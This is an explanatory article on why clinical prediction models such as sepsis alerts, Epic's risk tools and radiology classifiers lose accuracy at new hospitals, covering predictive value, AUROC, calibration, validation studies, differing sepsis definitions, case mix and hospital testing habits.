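# Clinical prediction models that fail at new hospitals

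## Clinical risk scores and how their accuracy is measured

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that turns facts about a patient, or an image of the patient, into a risk or a diagnosis. Diagnostic models estimate the probability that a patient has a condition now, and prognostic models estimate the probability of a later event, such as death within 30 days of a heart attack. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports that there are more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 300 for cardiovascular disease, and that very few models reach routine practice.

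Many of the prediction models that reach hospitals were developed elsewhere. Epic Systems, whose record software had 41% of the inpatient market in 2025, trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and offers them to its other customers, as Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. A hospital deciding whether to use one of these models has little to go on at first except the developer's accuracy figures. Models often lose accuracy at a new site, so it matters what those figures measure and which patients they are based on.

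### A sepsis score and an X-ray classifier

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. It affects about 1.7 million adults in the United States each year and contributes to more than 250,000 deaths, according to *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*. Hospitals want early warning because prompt treatment is associated with better survival. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines (2026) recommend antibiotics ideally within an hour of recognising septic shock or probable sepsis, though they rate the certainty of the evidence for that timing as very low.

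A sepsis score runs inside the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's software for patient records. Its inputs are entries that staff and laboratories make anyway, such as age, temperature, heart rate and blood counts. In the simplest kind of model, a logistic regression, the software multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

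The x's are the patient's values, and the b's are weights that the developer fitted on past patients. Newer scores often use large collections of decision trees instead of a single equation that a doctor could write down. Both kinds output a number. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

The hospital then sets an alert threshold, the score at or above which the software notifies staff. A nurse may go and examine the patient, or a team may gather at the bedside for a "sepsis huddle". If they also suspect sepsis, they take blood cultures and start antibiotics and fluids. According to Patel and colleagues, false alarms can lead to unnecessary tests and antibiotics, avoidable transfers to intensive care, and alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alerts that are usually wrong.

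*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an image classifier that takes the pixels of a hip radiograph and outputs the probability that the hip has a fracture. Its developers trained it on 17,587 radiographs from 6,768 patients. It is a deep learning model, meaning a neural network with many layers that learns its own features from labelled examples. A hospital would also choose a threshold for this model, and might move any image that scores above it to the front of the radiologist's queue. Classifiers that look for disease on chest X-rays work the same way.

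### Counting true and false alerts

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 inpatients, 70 develop sepsis. The prevalence, the share of patients in the group who have the condition, is 7%. A risk score flags 42 of those 70, so its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition who are flagged, is 42/70, or 60%. It does not flag 837 of the 930 patients without sepsis, so its specificity, the share of patients without the condition who are not flagged, is 837/930, or 90%. The 93 it does flag are false alerts.

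Staff receiving the 135 alerts want to know what share are real. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), here 42/135, or 31%.

Now move the score to a hospital where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, and leave its sensitivity and specificity exactly as they were.

| | Hospital with 7% prevalence | Hospital with 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With sepsis | 70 | 20 |
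| True alerts (60% of those with sepsis) | 42 | 12 |
| Missed cases | 28 | 8 |
| False alerts (10% of those without sepsis) | 93 | 98 |
| All alerts | 135 | 110 |
| PPV | 31% | 11% |

Nobody has touched the model, and its alerts are worth about a third as much. Staff at the first hospital assess about three flagged patients for each real case, and staff at the second assess about nine. The reason is that false alerts come from the large group without sepsis, which has hardly changed in size, while true alerts come from the small group with sepsis, which has shrunk from 70 to 20. The general formula is:

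PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

To get back to a PPV of 31% with the same sensitivity, the second hospital would need to cut its false alerts from 98 to about 27, which requires a specificity of about 97%.

In practice specificity also differs between hospitals, sometimes by enough to outweigh prevalence. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Epic's newer sepsis score at four US health systems, with sensitivity fixed at 60% at each. PPV was 20% at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where 1.8% of the visits analysed involved sepsis, but only 13% at the University of Michigan, where 4.1% did. Michigan's PPV was lower despite its higher prevalence because its specificity was 83%, against 96% in Cleveland. A developer's PPV is therefore a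 poor guide to the PPV elsewhere, and correcting it for prevalence alone can still leave a large error.

Some developers also report negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition. When the condition is rare, this share is high almost regardless of how well the score performs. If 2% of patients have the condition, a score that never flagged anyone would have a negative predictive value of 98%.

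Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as one prediction. Software that recalculates a score every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day for each patient. A researcher can count by visit, where one alert at any time before sepsis begins is a success, or judge each score by whether sepsis follows within, say, four hours. Wong and colleagues found that PPV ranged from 13% to 26% by visit and from 2% to 4% by individual score over four hours, at the same thresholds. Both measures are legitimate, but a hospital comparing two products needs to check that it has the same measure for each.

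### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold a hospital chooses. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alerts. To summarize a score's performance across all thresholds, developers most often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), also called the c statistic. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alert rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

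In a small example, two patients with sepsis have scores of 40 and 15, and five patients without it have scores of 30, 10, 8, 5 and 2. There are ten ways to pair a patient with sepsis with one without it. The 40 is higher than all five scores in the second group, and the 15 is higher than all but the 30. The patient with sepsis therefore has the higher score in nine of the ten pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90.

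No single AUROC threshold marks a good model in every field. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, point out that 0.8 might count as high in a field with strong predictors and 0.6 in a field where prediction is harder. AUROC also depends on case mix, the make-up of a hospital's patients by age, illness and severity. When patients are similar, their estimated risks are closer together and harder to rank correctly, so the same model can have a lower AUROC in a more uniform group even if its weights are sound.

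AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it misses much that matters to a hospital. The two hospitals in the table could have identical AUROCs. Halving every predicted risk would not change the AUROC, even though every patient would seem half as likely to fall ill.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of 10%, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition. If only 10 do, the model overestimates the risk twofold in that group. Calibration matters most when a doctor acts on the predicted risk. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of offering a biopsy to men whose risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overestimates that risk, many men will have biopsies they do not need. Calibration matters less when staff see only an alert, provided the hospital sets the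 alert threshold using its own data.

A model can predict the total number of deaths accurately and still be poorly calibrated for some patients. Riley and colleagues took a model of the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, fitted on 2,188 patients from the western United States, and applied it to 38,642 other patients from the same trial. The AUROC was 0.81, and the ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 1.01. But the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as they should be, was 0.72, a sign that the predictions were too extreme. The model overestimated risks above about 20%. Riley and colleagues argue that it could still be useful, since clinical decisions are more likely to depend on risks between 5% and 10%, where calibration was very good. Calibration therefore matters most near the risk at which a hospital would act.

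### Which patients the test used

Any of these measures can vary with the patients used to calculate it, and a model looks most accurate on the patients used to build it. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with records of 20,207 patients from a trauma care trial. They repeatedly drew samples of different sizes and fitted a model of the risk of death to each, using four real predictors and ten that were random noise. A model fitted on all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815. Models fitted on small samples, and tested on those same samples, had AUROCs from 0.7 to just under 1. This happens because a model fitted to few patients with many predictors overfits, meaning that it captures chance patterns in the sample that will not recur.

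Internal validation corrects for optimism, which is the overstatement of accuracy that comes from testing a model on the patients used to build it. The developer can test the model on held-out patients from the institution or institutions that supplied the training data. An alternative is bootstrapping, which Collins and colleagues prefer for all but very large datasets. The developer draws a new sample from the original patients with replacement, rebuilds the model on it, and measures how much better the rebuilt model does on that sample than on the original patients. The developer repeats this several hundred times, averages the gaps to estimate the optimism, and subtracts that average from the original accuracy figure.

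Internal validation can expose overfitting, but it cannot show how a model will perform under different conditions, because the test patients passed through the same scanners, laboratories and habits of care as the training patients. Recruiting at several hospitals does not change this if the developer pools the patients and splits them at random. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of models for gallbladder surgery, makes this point about two of the studies it covers. The hip fracture classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random split. This fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared fracture and non-fracture images from patients of similar age, sex, weight and history, and to 0.52, which is about chance, when they also matched the images on the scanner and the priority of the order. Much of the classifier's apparent skill had come from these patient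 and imaging differences, which the random split did not reveal because they were present in both the training and test sets.

Temporal validation tests a model on patients from the same institution in a later period. It can reveal drift, which often shows up in calibration while AUROC holds steady. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery, which researchers followed across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and mortality had dropped to 2.8%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout. Temporal validation cannot show how moving a model to another hospital affects its performance. Other hospitals measure and interpret things differently, which is why *Methodological standards for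 the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* treats a change of place as a bigger difference than a change of time.

External validation tests the finished model on patients from an institution that supplied none of its training data, though Van Calster and colleagues also count tests on patients from a later period at the original hospital. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting prediction studies, warns that in machine learning "validation data" can mean the data that developers used to tune the model. A hospital that reads "externally validated" in a brochure should therefore ask where the patients came from.

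A true external test shows whether a model stayed accurate in one new setting. Van Calster and colleagues call a single such study "only a snapshot", and even good results at dozens of sites do not guarantee good results at the next. Many models have not had even one external test. *Before Sepsis Strikes* found that, of 45 studies that predicted sepsis after surgery, 15 tested the main model on a later period, at another centre or through independent investigators, and 9 reported an explicit calibration analysis. Collins and colleagues suspect that the external tests that get published are mostly the favourable ones.

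Local validation tests a model on patients from the hospital that intends to use it. It is the only one of these tests that measures prevalence, PPV, calibration and the number of alerts at that hospital. Van Calster and colleagues recommend it before any model goes into use. They cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group, which means 5,000 to 10,000 patients at 2% prevalence and roughly 1,400 to 2,900 at 7%. A small hospital may need many months to collect them. The result holds only for the period of the test and covers only accuracy. Wong and colleagues had data on 227,091 hospital visits, but their design could not show whether the alerts reduced deaths.

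## How much accuracy models lose at new hospitals

A hospital that hasn't tested a model on its own patients can use published external tests to estimate roughly how far the model's AUROC might fall below the developer's figure. Most models in these tests lost accuracy, typically 0.03 to 0.05 of AUROC, and in some fields about a quarter lost roughly 0.10 or more.

### Epic's prediction tools

Patel and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed external tests of Epic's tools published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies covering over 2.3 million patients and pooled the AUROCs for the five tools tested in more than one study. The table compares their results with the figures in Epic's documentation. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the last column gives the loss as a share of the model's skill, the part of its AUROC above 0.5. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70, for example,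 is a loss of half the skill.

| Epic tool | Studies | Patients or stays | Epic's AUROC | Pooled external AUROC | Lowest and highest result | Skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 7 | 542,983 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 3% |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 922,754 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 42–55% |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 145,595 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 13% |
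| End-of-life care (risk of death) | 3 | 217,885 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 33% |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 93,863 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 56% |

The deterioration index lost little accuracy on average, but its accuracy varied considerably between hospitals. Within the Yale New Haven health system, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals. The lowest result, 0.63, came from a group of 500 patients with COVID-19, although two other COVID-19 groups had AUROCs of about 0.80.

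Patel and colleagues measured this spread with I², the percentage of the variation between results that is due to real differences rather than chance. It was at least 93% for all five tools. With samples this large, I² would be high even if hospitals differed only modestly, so the range of results is a better guide to what a hospital might get. The readmission model's results ranged from 0.76 at Duke Raleigh Hospital to 0.51, about the same as random guessing, among 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside the hospital.

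Case mix explains part of the end-of-life index's fall from 0.89 to 0.76. Two of the three studies included only patients with cancer. The index had an AUROC of 0.73 among 1,283 patients with metastatic disease at Stanford and 0.71 among 871 inpatients at Northwestern. Most of these patients were seriously ill, which makes them harder to rank by risk. The third study tested the index on 215,731 people aged 65 or over in the southeastern United States and found an AUROC of 0.82. When results vary this much, the pooling method gives small studies nearly as much weight as large ones, so the two cancer studies pull the average down. A health system using the index for older patients in general should expect an AUROC closer to 0.82, still 0.07 below Epic's figure.

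At an alert threshold of 45, the index flagged 63% of the Stanford patients who died within the study's time frame, but only 23% of the older adults who did.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and pointed to an independent validation of the current sepsis model at four health systems. This appears to be the study by Wong and colleagues, which found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. Those results are a good reason not to use the pooled 0.65 to predict how version 2 will perform. The change of version does not explain the gap in the table, because Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 was also for version 1. The spokesperson added that Epic advises customers to validate and customise its models locally.

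### Heart disease, intensive care and radiology

The same pattern appears in models from many other developers. *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) collected 2,030 external tests of cardiovascular models published between 1990 and 2015. The median AUROC was 0.77 in the developers' data and 0.73 in the external tests. Of the tests that reported an AUROC, 81% had a lower value than in the developers' data. The median loss of skill, measured as AUROC above the 0.5 expected by chance, was 11%, and a quarter of the tests showed a loss of 32% or more.

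Models lost more skill when the new patients were less like the original ones. Two clinicians judged how closely each pair of groups was related by comparing where the patients were recruited, who was eligible, what treatment they received, when they were treated and how long researchers followed them. The median loss of skill was 4% for closely related groups, 9% for related groups and 17% for distantly related groups. If a model's developers reported an AUROC of 0.80, these losses would lower it to about 0.79, 0.77 and 0.75. In a quarter of the tests on distantly related groups, the model lost at least 42% of its skill, which would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.67 or below.

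A hospital can compare its patients with those used to develop the model before it has any results, if the developer describes them in enough detail. Wessler and colleagues warn that this takes clinical expertise, because small differences can matter a great deal. A model developed on emergency patients may rank patients by risk less well if it is used only on those admitted to a ward.

The AUROCs that developers report can also be a poor guide to which of two models is better. CHADS2 and CHA2DS2-VASc are scores for the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In development, CHADS2 had an AUROC of 0.82 and CHA2DS2-VASc had 0.61. In external tests, their median AUROCs were 0.65 (37 tests) and 0.66 (45 tests). The AUROC of the original EuroSCORE ranged from 0.48 to 0.90 over 94 external tests.

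The average loss is similar in intensive care, where most of the models are newer and use machine learning. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) compared internal and external AUROCs for 82 studies. The average loss was 0.037, but 49.5% of the models lost more than 0.05, and the largest loss was 0.391. AUROC rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5% of cases, which Rockenschaub and colleagues take as a sign that the two groups of patients differed. The evidence covers a narrow set of hospitals, since 83% of the studies used one or both of two public American datasets.

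AUROC can also understate the practical loss. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, in which AUROC fell only slightly at a new hospital. The organisers also scored the models on whether their warnings came at a useful time, between 12 hours before sepsis began and 3 hours after. On that measure, using the models at the new hospital was worse than making no predictions.

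*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers studies published up to April 2021. Of 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) performed worse on external images. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). Yu and colleagues found no study features associated with larger losses, so a hospital has little basis for predicting from a study's design whether an imaging model will stay accurate there.

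*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), a more recent review, found a median AUROC loss of about 0.03, but it includes only six studies and is weak evidence of a typical loss. In one of the six, a program that looks for neck fractures on CT scans kept its sensitivity (85% in the original data, 86% in older trauma patients), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. The share of patients without a fracture whom it wrongly flagged therefore rose fivefold, from 6% to 30%, giving radiologists more false alarms to check.

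### Two sepsis models in new emergency departments

Some models do perform well at new hospitals. Duke Health developed Sepsis Watch, a machine learning model, for its own hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system, in 2020 and 2021. Its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, higher than any result in the table of Epic's tools.

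The study also reported an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.177 to 0.252. This curve plots PPV against sensitivity at every threshold, so the area is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. By this average, about one in six to one in four flagged patients at Summa would have had sepsis, so most alerts would be false. A random ranking would have an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so when sepsis is rare, a value that looks poor beside an AUROC of 0.95 can still be a large improvement on chance.

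Valan and colleagues conclude that the model is robust and portable. Their result is good evidence that a sepsis model can work outside the system that built it, but all four sites belong to one health system, and Duke researchers co-wrote the paper. Some of the model's AUROC of 0.95 probably also reflects the patients, because an emergency department sees many people with minor complaints whom a model can easily rank below the seriously ill. The same model might score lower on a ward.

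*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes the model's use in two emergency departments at a children's health system. The software alerted a nurse when a child's score exceeded a threshold, and clinicians then called a sepsis huddle. The researchers assessed the model using definitions that accounted for the threshold and when alerts arrived in practice, and found that it performed worse than the vendor had reported.

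Only 0.34% of visits to these departments after the alert went live were sepsis cases (1,114 of 331,061). At that prevalence, even a hypothetical model with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a PPV of about 5%.

Care got faster after the alert was introduced. The average time to the first dose of intravenous fluid fell by 16.7 minutes, and the time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change at the edge of statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4% of sepsis cases, which could be due to chance. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the alert's effect from that of other changes in care over the same years, but the results suggest that a model can be somewhat useful even if it performs worse than its vendor reported.

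### Why developers' figures tend to be high

A developer can follow normal practice and still publish an accuracy figure that is too high, partly because of overfitting. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging* found that many imaging studies had no separate test set and tested the algorithm on its training data.

Choosing the best of several models and reporting its accuracy on the same test set makes the model look better than it is, even if the test patients were held out of training. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model, all with a true AUROC of 0.75, and measures each on a test set small enough that the results typically vary by 0.02 either way. If the errors were independent, the best version would appear to have an AUROC of about 0.79. In practice the gain is smaller, because all 20 versions are tested on the same patients and tend to make similar errors,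 but the reported AUROC will still tend to be too high. This bias also affects the reviews. Where a study compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one that did best in internal validation, so part of the average loss of 0.037 probably comes from good luck that did not repeat at the second hospital.

Reported accuracy also depends on which sites supply the data. Epic's AUROC for readmission came from one site, with a confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.74. The interval is narrow because the site had many patients, and it does not include the differences between hospitals, which were far larger in the external tests. Sites that supply data to a developer may also have more complete records than a typical customer, or staff who know the software better.

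Developers also decide what counts as a success. A sepsis model will look better if an alert counts as correct even when a doctor has already started treatment, or if the outcome definition leaves out the cases that are hardest to recognise. Including many healthy patients in the test also raises AUROC. Any of these choices may be reasonable for the developer's purpose, but the resulting accuracy figure will not apply to a hospital that wants early warning about patients staff have not yet recognised as ill.

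Patel and colleagues list overfitting, different patients, changes over time and different alert thresholds as possible reasons why Epic's figures were higher than theirs. Thresholds cannot explain a gap in AUROC, which does not depend on them. The other three are plausible, but the pooled data cannot show how much each contributed.

There is some evidence that external tests give better results when a model's developers run them. Wessler and colleagues found that the change in skill was 9.8 percentage points more favourable when the external test appeared in the same article as the model than when unrelated authors ran it. After adjustment for how similar the patients were and other factors, the difference shrank to 5.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. Developers may get better results partly because they test on patients more like those used to build the model.

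### Tests that nobody publishes

Publication bias could make the typical loss look smaller or larger than it is. Developers may hold back unfavourable tests, and Patel and colleagues note that they excluded conference abstracts and papers without an AUROC, which could have removed unfavourable results. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious publication bias in intensive care, but they suggest that researchers who plan an external test may build more transferable models from the start. If so, models without such a test would lose more than 0.037 on average.

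Publication bias could also cause independent studies of widely sold models, such as Epic's, to overstate the average loss of accuracy, because hospitals have more reason to publish a large failure than a finding that the model works as advertised. None of these reviews measures this effect.

A larger gap in the evidence is that many models have no published external test. Wessler and colleagues found none for 58% of the cardiovascular models, and Rockenschaub and colleagues found none for 85% of the intensive care studies. A hospital considering one of these models can estimate its accuracy only from the developer's figure and from how other models performed at new hospitals.

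## What a model assumes about the hospital it was built in

A model can run at a new hospital without software errors and still give wrong results. Its weights reflect patterns in the records of one group of patients treated by one group of staff, and those patterns carry over only as far as the new hospital resembles the old one. The outcome definition, case mix, prevalence, tests ordered, data fields, treatment, equipment and alert threshold all matter. Developers rarely state these conditions, but a hospital can check most of them before testing the model on patients.

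### What counts as sepsis

An outcome definition is the rule for deciding which patients count as having had the condition, and from what time. Sepsis has no definitive test, so researchers write rules that software can apply to the EHR. Three rules are common in the United States, and they often give different results for the same patient.

Researchers usually define sepsis using Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition from 2016. Software that applies it checks for suspected infection, meaning a culture of blood or another body fluid together with antibiotics. It also checks for organ dysfunction, meaning a rise of at least 2 points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which grades six organ systems.

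The federal agency that runs Medicare uses a measure called SEP-1 to judge hospitals' sepsis care. SEP-1 keeps an older definition of sepsis and affects what hospitals are paid (Al-Sultani, Inglis and colleagues, 2025, *Sepsis in silico*). According to *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, severe sepsis under SEP-1 requires a documented suspicion of infection, at least two signs of inflammation (such as fever or a fast pulse) and acute organ dysfunction, all within six hours. Organ dysfunction here means crossing a fixed cut-off, such as a creatinine level above 2.0 mg/dL, a sign of poor kidney function.

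The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the third rule, the Adult Sepsis Event, to count cases after the fact. It requires a blood culture, organ dysfunction and, with some exceptions, four consecutive days of new antibiotics.

Suppose a patient has a fever, a fast pulse and a creatinine level that rises from 1.0 to 2.2. Doctors take cultures and give antibiotics for only two days. This patient can count as a case under Sepsis-3 and SEP-1 but not as an Adult Sepsis Event. Another patient, whose temperature, pulse, breathing and white cell count all stay near normal, can count under Sepsis-3 and as an Adult Sepsis Event but not under SEP-1.

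In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model against all three definitions. The study took place at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, and covered its two large academic hospitals, five community hospitals and two small critical access hospitals. Epic fixed the model's structure and inputs, and the health system trained it on about 250,000 of its own encounters (hospital stays or emergency department visits) from early 2023, using Sepsis-3 as the outcome.

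The health system then put the model into silent running, computing scores on live patients without showing them to staff. From 17 March to 31 August 2024, the software scored every adult in the hospitals. Dutta and colleagues excluded stays of less than an hour, which left 198,494 encounters.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
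| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The patients and the scores are the same in every column. Changing only the definition moved the AUROC by 0.09, which is more than the 0.03 to 0.05 that models typically lose at a new hospital. A gap between the AUROC a developer reports and the one found in an external test can therefore come entirely from a difference in definitions.

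Which sepsis definition gives the best result also depends on the measure. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gives a higher AUPRC because more than twice as many encounters meet it. A supplier could truthfully quote an AUROC of 0.94 to a hospital where the model would score 0.85 under the definition the hospital uses for its own records.

Dutta and colleagues do not establish what caused the differences. Training on Sepsis-3 cannot fully explain them, since the model ranked patients better under SEP-1. Timing probably matters, because SEP-1 marks onset later, when the model has more data, while the Adult Sepsis Event typically marks it less than two hours after arrival. The SEP-1 criteria also consist largely of vital signs and laboratory values, the kind of data the model uses.

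Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the model performed about as well as Epic had reported. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 at the three health systems that supplied its original training data. At 60% sensitivity, PPV was 20% at Mass General Brigham and 14% to 20% in Epic's test. Dutta and colleagues suggest that training on local data may explain why performance did not drop. Even so, PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold, and the study covers only one health system.

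Two studies can also use the same definition of sepsis but date its onset differently. Dutta and colleagues dated onset from the first culture or antibiotic, while Wong and colleagues dated it from when a patient first met the full Sepsis-3 criteria. The median warning times of 1.9 to 10.3 hours in Wong's study are therefore not comparable with the 3.4 hours in Dutta's study at Mass General Brigham, although both tested version 2.

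Both starting points may differ from the moment when a doctor would want to act. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres, using case descriptions based on eight real patients with sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that gives three or four hours' warning of Sepsis-3 could therefore still prompt treatment too late. The survey used only eight cases, and sepsis is easier to spot in a written summary than on a busy ward, so the true gap may be smaller.

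Software can also follow a definition exactly and still mislabel a patient. Sepsis-3 depends on a rise in the SOFA score, so the software needs to know the patient's usual score. When earlier results are missing, researchers often assume it was zero, as the study protocol *Towards novel BIOmarkers to diagnose SEPsis (BIOSEP) in the emergency room* does. A patient with long-standing kidney disease and a creatinine level of 2.3 has 2 SOFA points on an ordinary day. At a hospital that has treated her for years, the software will find no change, but at one that has never treated her, it will count the same creatinine level as new organ dysfunction. It will then label her a sepsis case if she gets a blood culture and antibiotics for a chest infection.

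### Which patients get a score, and how many are ill

Dutta and colleagues also broke down the results by how patients entered the hospital. The table gives the AUROC for each group.

| Patients | Encounters | Prevalence (Sepsis-3) | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Emergency department only, not admitted | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 (6 cases) |
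| Admitted through the emergency department | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Admitted after surgery | 9,704 | 2.2% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. In the full group, about 70% of the patients without sepsis went home from the emergency department, and many of them are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. Among admitted patients, the model has to separate sepsis from pneumonia, heart failure and other serious illness.

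Dutta and colleagues also found that the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours varied by location. It was 0.90 for scores in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that plans to use the alerts only on its wards should therefore ignore an AUROC that includes emergency visits.

Case mix may also explain part of the variation in AUROC between the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. At the University of Michigan, 39% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department and the AUROC was 0.82. At Emory Healthcare, 72% did and the AUROC was 0.90. Sepsis that begins after admission is harder to predict because it develops in patients who are already ill for other reasons.

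A model's alerts can be right more often in a group of patients for whom its AUROC is lower. At the thresholds that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, positive predictive value (PPV) was higher for patients admitted through the emergency department (19.5%) than for all encounters at Mass General Brigham (11.4%), because sepsis was over three times as common in the emergency department group.

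Prevalence affects the predicted risks as well as the PPV. In a logistic regression, the constant b₀ reflects how common the condition was in the training data. If patients with and without sepsis look the same at both hospitals and only the prevalence differs, the correct odds at the new hospital are:

local odds = predicted odds × (local prevalence odds ÷ training prevalence odds)

Suppose a model trained at 7% prevalence gives a patient a 20% risk. If the patient is at a hospital with 2% prevalence, their odds should be multiplied by the ratio of the prevalence odds, (0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.07/0.93), or 0.27. This lowers the odds from 0.25 to about 0.068, a risk of about 6%. The software's arithmetic is correct, but the risk it displays is about three times too high. A model made of decision trees has the same problem, though it has no single constant to inspect.

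### Which tests staff order, and when

Epic discloses that version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model gives unreliable scores during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count result is available. It found that early scores varied widely without one and recommends discarding them.

Wong and colleagues followed this rule, so they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis encounters at Emory, 15.4% at Oregon Health & Science University, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan. Hospitals differ in how quickly they draw blood and run the test, so the same rule removes a different share of patients at each one.

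The published accuracy figures exclude these encounters. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The practical loss is probably smaller, because Sepsis-3 counts only patients whose doctors took cultures and gave antibiotics, and some of these doctors would already have suspected sepsis. But at a hospital with a slow laboratory, the model is unlikely to help with patients who arrive very ill.

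Staff test patients more when they are worried about them, so the existence of a test result is itself a clue to how sick a patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with severe, life-threatening disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients.

The timing of a test is informative too. Hospitals collect most routine blood samples early in the morning to have results ready for ward rounds, so a sample taken at another hour often means someone was concerned about the patient. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms in patient data, notes that the hour at which a test is ordered predicts death, in some cases better than the result does.

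A model can learn a hospital's testing habits as if they were facts about disease. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients at one hospital have sepsis. Doctors there measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, in only 100 patients, including all 30 with sepsis. Simply having a lactate result then indicates a 30% risk of sepsis. At a second hospital with the same number of patients and sepsis cases, nurses measure lactate in everyone on arrival. A model that treats having a result as a sign of sepsis would raise the scores of all 970 patients without it.

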